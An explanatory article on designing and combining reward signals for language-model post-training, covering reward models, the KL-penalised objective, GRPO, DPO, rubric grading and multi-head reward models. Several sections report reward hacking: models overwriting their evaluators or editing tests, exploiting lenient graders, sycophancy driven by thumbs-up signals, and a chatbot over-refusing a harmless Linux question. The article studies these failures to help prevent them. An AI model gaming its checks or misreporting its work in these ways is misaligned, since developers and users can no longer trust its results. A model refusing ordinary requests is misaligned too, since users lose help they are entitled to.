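# Designing and combining rewards to align language models with several objectives

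## Language models, rewards and several objectives at once

Multi-objective reward design means deciding which qualities of a language model's responses to score and how to combine the scores into a signal that trains or steers the model. A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of text, then adapt it to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. This second phase, called post-training, relies largely on scoring responses and using an algorithm to make the highly rated ones more probable.

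Developers usually want a language model's responses to have several qualities. A summary should be accurate and short. An assistant should explain household chemistry but refuse to explain nerve agents. However, the standard training algorithms take a single number per response, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, or find a method that avoids that decision.

### The policy and its samples

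Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, uses the word policy for a rule that chooses actions. A language model is a policy $\pi$ that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

A 200-token response is therefore the result of 200 random draws, and two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. A response sampled during training is called a rollout.

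*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how the standard language-model setting differs from textbook reinforcement learning. In the textbook setting, a thermostat controller acts, observes the new temperature and acts again. With a language model, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and one reward arrives at the end. If the response is 200 tokens long, that reward doesn't indicate which of them earned it.

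### Fitting a reward model to choices

Some scorers are simple programs, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a reward model on judgements. Annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links those choices to scores:

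$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the formula predicts that annotators choose the first about 73% of the time.

To build the reward model, engineers typically take a language model and add a small layer that produces one number from the network's internal state at the last token. They then train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1, and 1.31 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. According to Lambert, most practitioners make only one pass over the data, because reward models overfit easily.

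The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. The added constant may vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. An answer to a cookery question that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to a legal question that scores 1. Earlier work often shifted the scores to average zero, but this is a convention and adds no information about how quality compares across prompts. The choices do determine the size of the gaps between answers to the same prompt, on a scale set by how consistently annotators agree.

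### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

With a scorer in hand, the usual training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

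This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt it can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself: the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, normalised.

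Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.8\times e^{0}=0.8$ and $0.2\times e^{2}\approx1.478$, which sum to 2.278. The optimal policy therefore gives A with probability 0.351 and B with probability 0.649. Its expected reward is 0.649 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.474, so the objective is 0.412. Always answering B would raise the expected reward to 1, but the KL penalty would be $0.5\times\log 5\approx0.805$. The objective would then be 0.195, slightly below the 0.200 that the reference model achieves without training.

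Adding 3 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{6}$ cancels in the normalisation. It therefore doesn't matter here that the Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to an additive constant. Doubling the rewards, so that B earns 2 instead of 1, raises B's probability to 0.932, exactly as halving $\beta$ would. The scale of a reward thus determines how strongly it shifts the policy away from the reference model and, when several rewards are summed, how much influence it has relative to the others.

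### Four ways of using a reward

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Practical methods approach the optimum by other routes. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) of the objective above. Let $d_\pi(x,y)$ be the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. Then

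$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\beta\,d_\pi(x,y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that makes the sampled response more probable. The bracket is a number that sets the size and sign of that change. Raw rewards make the gradient estimate noisy, so the algorithms subtract a baseline and use the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected.

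Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early human-feedback training, gets its baseline from a second trained network, the value model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The reward model's score normally arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at every token. PPO also limits each update by maximising $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)$, where $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and $A$ is the advantage. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage gets no further push from a batch once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled. PPO needs a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models held in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value).

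**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and applies group standardisation, which means subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. If one of four rollouts is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure; if two are correct, they are +1 and −1. Rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0 would give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, which causes problems when several rewards are summed. Lambert notes that prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail get larger advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason, but may learn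 less from hard problems with a single success. The original GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. With 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04, *DeepSeekMath* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Many later reasoning runs drop the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does while scoring mathematical answers with a rule-based verifier. Without the penalty ($\beta=0$), the closed-form optimum no longer applies, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

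**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form optimum around to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(d_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\log Z(x)\big)$, where $d_{\pi^*}$ is the log-ratio for the optimal policy. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

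$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\pi(x,y_c)-d_\pi(x,y_r)\big]\Big),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. The two-response example confirms the algebra. The optimal policy multiplied B's probability by 3.244 and A's by 0.439; the logarithms of those ratios differ by 2, and $\beta=0.5$ times 2 returns the original reward gap of 1. In this basic form the training data carry only which response won, so any weighing of objectives has to happen before or during the labelling. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert's later verdict is less favourable. The loss widens the gap between the two responses and can lower the probability of both, and the pairs often come from other or older models, which may be why methods that sample fresh responses have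 tended to do better.

The simplest method, **best-of-$n$**, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system samples $n$ responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. In the example above, a single sample is B with probability 0.2, the best of four is B with probability $1-0.8^4\approx0.59$, and the best of eight is B with probability 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching the final reward has no effect, but stretching one of its components can still reorder the candidates. Fine-tuning the model on the winning responses is a closely related method called rejection sampling.

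### From one number to a vector

Lambert reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a program, and the chat model refuses, saying that harming living beings is unethical. A scorer for safety alone could rate that refusal highly, while a scorer for helpfulness would rate it near the bottom. Lambert attributes the failure to the balance developers chose when curating the data and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, rather than to the training method.

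With $m$ objectives, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a vector of component rewards, $\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_m(x,y)\big)$. A combination rule turns this vector into one combined reward. The most common rule is the weighted sum, $w_1r_1+\dots+w_mr_m$. Other options are a product and a gate, which counts one component only if another passes a threshold. The following invented example scores four responses to one question on correctness and brevity, each from 0 to 1. The three middle columns are weighted sums, with the weight on correctness first. The gated column uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7 but counts brevity only when correctness is at least 0.5.

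| Response | Correctness | Brevity | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.84** | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.70** | 0.78 | 0.66 | **0.66** |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 | **0.75** | 0.12 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Response D loses under every rule in the table and would lose under any positive weights, because B is both more correct and briefer. Each of A, B and C beats each of the others on some objective, so they form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Choosing among them requires a judgement about what matters, which the weights or the gate encode. With a heavy weight on brevity, the mostly wrong response C wins. Adding the gate makes B win with the same weights.

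Researchers usually draw the front for whole policies, plotting each trained model by its average score on every objective. The convexity of the set of attainable outcomes determines whether a weighted sum can reach every point on this front. The prompt-by-prompt shift in Bradley-Terry scores matters more here than it did for a single reward, because it still cancels between responses to the same prompt in a weighted sum with fixed weights, but not in a product or a gate. For example, adding 2 to every correctness score for one prompt can move responses that failed a gate's threshold above it.

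### Reward hacking

A scorer only approximates what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward while the intended quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward scores higher on new prompts too, but the higher score no longer reflects what the developers want. Typical results are long, confident answers that are no more useful, or strings of rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. Hand-written checks can also be hacked, as when a coding agent passes its tests by editing them.

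Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic that shows the gap. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model only. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Both reward models came from the same pool of human choices, so this test probably misses any error that the two halves share. A stronger KL penalty reduces the damage at a given distance from the reference model, but Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward. Each extra objective adds a scorer with its own errors, which the policy can exploit.

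### How rewards multiplied

Early human-feedback training used one score. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on human choices between short clips, and by 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used a reward model fitted to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. That model was trained only on annotators' overall rankings, so a single score had to cover helpfulness, truth and harm. Developers then began to separate these qualities. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (2022) had one model for preference and another for rule violations, and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a stage that combined correctness checks on reasoning problems with preference reward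 models for general requests. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were also combining skills from separate models. They train specialist teachers with separate reinforcement learning, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train a single student on its own responses to match them.

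## Choosing a scorer for each objective

Developers first need a list of objectives and a scorer for each one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reward signals are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and true to the company's tone. Words like these are too vague to score. "Helpful" could mean that the chatbot solved the customer's problem, that an annotator preferred its reply or that the customer clicked thumbs-up, and each meaning calls for a different scorer.

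| Scorer | What it measures | Main cost | How often it gives a usable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Which response annotators would choose | Thousands of human comparisons | Almost always, because scores are continuous |
| Programmatic check | Whether an answer matches a key, code passes tests or text fits a format | Writing keys and tests; running them is cheap | Only when some rollouts pass and others fail |
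| Grading model with a rubric | How many written criteria a response meets | Writing rubrics, plus calls to a large model for every response | Usually, until the policy meets every criterion |
| Task success metric | Whether the job is complete, such as a refund issued or a bug fixed | A realistic simulated environment and a full run per score | Rarely on hard tasks, and only at the end |
| User feedback | How real users react | A live product whose users meet experimental models | Rarely; about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot |

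The last column matters because group standardisation gives every rollout an advantage of zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. If a rollout passes a check with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both passes and failures with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is 99% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.05$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. Rubrics help with hard prompts because they give partial credit, but on easy prompts every response can get full credit, which again makes the advantages zero. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups.

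### How each scorer errs

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of scoring errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which a scorer rewards wrong responses and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If the true reward $r^*$ is 0 or 1 and errors strike at random, the expected measured reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

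Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term, so the errors multiply the learning signal by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances, which gives $J\approx0.90$. A language model used as the checker had a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%, which gives $J\approx0.50$.

Training often works even when $J$ is low. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well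 it will work as a reward.

**Programmatic checks** of final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, nearly every answer they accept is correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58%. Much of this error depends on how the checker is configured. Four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Unit tests instead err by accepting incorrect code, since no finite set of tests catches every bug. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests. The problem is worse when the model can edit the tests. One small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts while solving 1.2% of the problems.

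**Grading models** tend to accept responses too readily, and trivial text can be enough to trigger acceptance. In one run against a vulnerable grader, the phrase "Thought Process:" made up 94% of the outputs.

**Learned reward models** can react strongly to wording. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two good responses to a request for a sentence containing "dense". The reward model Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while a grading model with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Language models trained with learned reward models also commonly exploit them by writing long, confident answers.

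**Task success metrics** are harder to satisfy with words alone, but a script still has to decide whether the task succeeded. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 frontier models exploited such scripts in tool-use tasks at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Hardening the scripts cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. These rates come from audits of finished models, and the survey found no study that measured such errors during training. Simulation is also imperfect. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes training a coding model at the software company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate.

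**User feedback** avoids that problem, but it is noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's messages would receive a heart reaction. The model worked well as an evaluator, with an average score that correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten versions of the chatbot. They then used it as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. The weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, while the weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. Even with about a million live prompts per version, the 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from below 1% to about 19%.

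Users often leave a heart reaction as they say goodbye, and the share of model replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports related biases at Meta, where people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and to skip it after a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, that team stopped optimising these signals directly and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. OpenAI had added a thumbs-up signal when training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy in 2025.

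Behavioural signals in a coding product also have loopholes. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Its model, Composer, learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

### Rubric rewards step by step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a procedure for medical and scientific questions that no program can mark. First, a strong language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a grader can judge alone. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). Next, a grading model marks each criterion as met ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

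$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights are 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfalls. The writer phrases Pitfalls so that a response earns credit for avoiding the error.

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 mEq but recommends about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two Essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend about 150), three Important ones (explain the partial dose, show the steps before noting the reduced dose, use the patient's data), one Optional and one Pitfall, so the weights sum to 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula, uses the patient's data and shows its arithmetic, then recommends all 780 mEq. A strict grader credits only the formula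 (1.0) and the use of the patient's data (0.7), for a reward of $1.7/5.3 \approx 0.32$. A lenient grader also credits the criterion about steps, although the response never notes a reduced dose, which raises the reward for this dangerous answer to 0.45, nearly half the maximum.

The alternative is to show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but nobody can see how the grader weighed the criteria against each other. This method gave the best results in the experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and 16 rollouts per prompt. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat an overall rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms.

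In a smaller experiment on held-out HealthBench prompts, a plain rating as the reward led to a score of 23.9%, and a rating against a reference answer led to 31.7%. Rubrics led to only 32.0% when a model wrote them without reference answers, 35.9% when a model wrote them with reference answers, and 34.8% when physicians wrote them. Most of the benefit over a plain rating may therefore come from having expert answers to work from. Importance labels didn't help in another comparison, where the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

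Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests. Four small models answered each request with varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model turned the possible failures into yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. The same large model then graded each response on each question from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 grades to reduce noise. Where a program could check the requirement exactly, they included its result (0 or 100) in the average. They kept the 40% of response pairs that differed most on some criterion and used the weighted average to choose the winner of each pair for DPO.

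| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO with Skywork's choices | DPO with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions, average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | **78.6** |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | **75.3** |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | **84.1** |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | **55.1** | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | **44.8** | 36.2 |

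Checklists worked better than the reward model for following detailed instructions, while the reward model did better on general requests. On safety, checklists picked the better response in 71.4% of benchmark pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Grading each question 25 times took about four days on eight H100 processors. Grading five times instead cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent. Using the program and the grading model together scored 75.3 on FollowBench, against 73.6 and 73.8 for using either alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a similar result for combining answer checks on closed problems with rubrics on open ones. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards also use many small yes/no judgements, applied to safety.

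### How rubric graders fail

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and the main evaluation, so their tests could miss any weakness of that grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, then regraded the responses with three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

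The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the grader passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response hadn't stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic instead of the exact claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors but in nearly the same proportions, so narrower criteria should help with either grader.

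A better grader doesn't make up for what a rubric omits. After medical training with the strong grader, the three reference models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. Their evidence is correlational, but it suggests adding criteria against false, irrelevant and padded content. Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit on HealthBench from their Pitfall criteria (37.2% with or without them), but HealthBench itself puts about three quarters of its weight on inclusion, so it may not be a sensitive test of such criteria.

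Policies start exploiting some grader biases sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response showed a chosen feature. On an instruction-following dataset, Qwen3-4B began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 steps, one for a rigid format after 301 and one for self-praise after 478. It never exploited two of the eight biases they planted across two datasets. Features that already accompanied good answers early in training spread fastest. Because exploitation can take hundreds of steps to begin, a short pilot run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

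*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades on a random subset of criteria at each step. *OPD Before RL* found that a policy increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when the requested explanation was missing. The paper's regrading prompt requires the grader to quote supporting text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that using several graders reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier graders provide about as much information as two independent votes.

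### Splitting and merging objectives

The case for splitting is older than rubric rewards. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, replaced one preference score for long answers with three reward models. One judged the relevance of each sub-sentence, one the factual accuracy of each sentence and one the completeness of the whole answer. Each token received

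$$r_t=\sum_k w_k R_k(\text{segment ending at }t)$$

minus the usual KL penalty, with a term left out wherever no segment ended and with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. In their example, a two-sentence answer starts with the false claim that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly says that it boils at a lower temperature there. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the first sentence earns $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, the second $0.3+0.5=0.8$, and completeness adds 0.3 at the end. The answer scores 0.9 in total, but the penalty still lands on the false sentence.

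The split made judging easier. Annotators needed about six minutes per question with or without it, and they agreed more often on specific errors than on overall preference. The completeness model predicted held-out comparisons with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. In human comparisons of the trained policies, the three-reward version won 30.5% of the time, lost 24.5% and tied on the rest. This is a modest gain for a small model (T5-large). Removing one reward at a time showed that the objectives conflicted. Without the relevance reward, average length on the development set rose from 102 to 179 as the policy copied passages from its sources. Without the factual reward, answers became more relevant but less accurate.

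An objective is worth splitting when its parts can conflict, when different scorers suit them, or when a grader could pass one part and overlook another. Too much splitting causes double counting. If two of a rubric's three equally weighted criteria measure brevity, brevity determines two thirds of the reward. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes removing a criterion and asking whether anything changes besides the allocation of points. If nothing else changes, the criterion is redundant. A prerequisite can still be a separate check. For example, code must compile before it can pass its tests, but the two results provide different information.

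Even careful rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found some redundancy in 53% of the expert-written criteria that responses already passed. Correlation alone doesn't justify merging criteria, though. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria correlated at 0.60 on average, which suggests two or three underlying qualities, yet each criterion still affected some decisions to accept or reject a report. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates, because similar criteria from graders in different roles may indicate something important. An explicit weight would express that importance more transparently.

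Paunova advises first checking how objectives correlate, and suggests that highly correlated ones, such as helpfulness and engagement, may not need separate treatment. But in the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, yet training harder on hearts still lowered helpfulness. Correlations in current responses may not hold after optimisation, so it is safer to merge two scores only when they would still agree on responses written to exploit one of them.

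### A decision table

The table below applies these choices to Paunova's customer service chatbot, imagined here as an online shop's support assistant. It splits "helpful" into solving the problem and stating the shop's rules correctly, because a simulated order system can check the first and a grading model can check the second. The reward leaves out customer ratings because they are rare and easy to raise with flattery, but they remain useful for comparing finished versions of the chatbot.

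| Objective, stated so that it can be scored | Scorer | Expected signal | Likely exploit | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order system ends in the state the customer asked for | Task success in a simulated shop | Sparse on difficult requests | Issuing refunds to close cases | Compare the whole order record; block write access to the grader |
| Every statement about shop rules is correct | Grading model with the rules as reference, one claim per criterion | Frequent at first, then saturates | Mentioning the right topic with the wrong rule | Regrade a sample with a model from another company; add criteria for false claims |
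| The reply admits when the rules give no answer | Grading model on questions with known answer status | Mixed at first | Hedging on every question | Include answerable questions and penalise needless hedging |
| The reply refuses harmful requests | Reward model trained on safety comparisons | Continuous | Refusing anything unusual | Test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| The reply stays within a word limit for its request type | Program | Frequent until most replies comply | Empty or clipped replies | Read the shortest replies that score well |
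| The tone fits the company | Reward model trained on the support team's choices | Continuous | Stock phrases and flattery | Compare pairs that differ only in flattery |
| Customers are satisfied | Thumbs-up rate, for comparing versions only | Rare | Cheerful goodbyes | Confirm that it tracks solved cases |

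## Training reward models that score several qualities

An online shop that wants its support chatbot to refuse harmful requests and keep to the company's tone needs two learned scores. The shop can train a separate network for each score or one network that produces both. The choice affects how much training costs and how far errors in one score spread to the other.

### Three architectures

The simplest arrangement is one reward model per objective. Each model $r_k$ minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_c)-r_k(x,y_r)\big)$, on its own set of comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 used two such models. *UniARM* (2026) describes an earlier method, GenARM, that also trains one reward model per objective and combines them linearly with a vector of preference weights. Every rollout has to pass through every reward model, so the compute required grows with the number of objectives.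 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

A multi-head model shares most of that work. One language model turns the prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, $f_\theta(x,y)$, which is its internal state at the last token. Each objective then has a head, a set of weights $w_k$ that converts those numbers into a score. Developers usually train the heads on ratings and minimise the squared error:

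$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_{k\in K(x,y)}\big(w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y)-s_k\big)^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the rating on objective $k$, and $K(x,y)$ contains only the objectives that somebody rated for this response. Leaving out missing ratings lets developers merge datasets that cover different qualities. The extra heads cost almost nothing. On an 8-billion-parameter model with $d=4096$, 19 heads add 77,824 weights, about 0.001% of the total.

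A gated model adds a small network $g$ that computes a weight for each head from the prompt alone. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Training uses pairwise choices, with $b$ a learned scale:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y),\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(b\,[R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)]\big).$$

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Linux process. The helpfulness head gives a proper answer 0.9 and a refusal 0.2, while the safety head gives them 0.4 and 0.9 because of the word "kill". With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, the refusal scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.50. A gate that has learned to recognise programming questions might use weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, and then the answer scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.27. The gate gives all responses to one prompt the same weights, so for any single prompt the gated score is an ordinary weighted sum.

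### What the HelpSteer ratings measure

Multi-head models need rated responses. Nvidia released an influential set in *HelpSteer* (2023), in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall. Correctness is whether it is factually accurate and includes everything the prompt asked for. Coherence is whether it is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition. Complexity runs from language a child could understand to difficult language, and verbosity from direct to wordy. These last two attributes describe style, so a higher score is not necessarily better.

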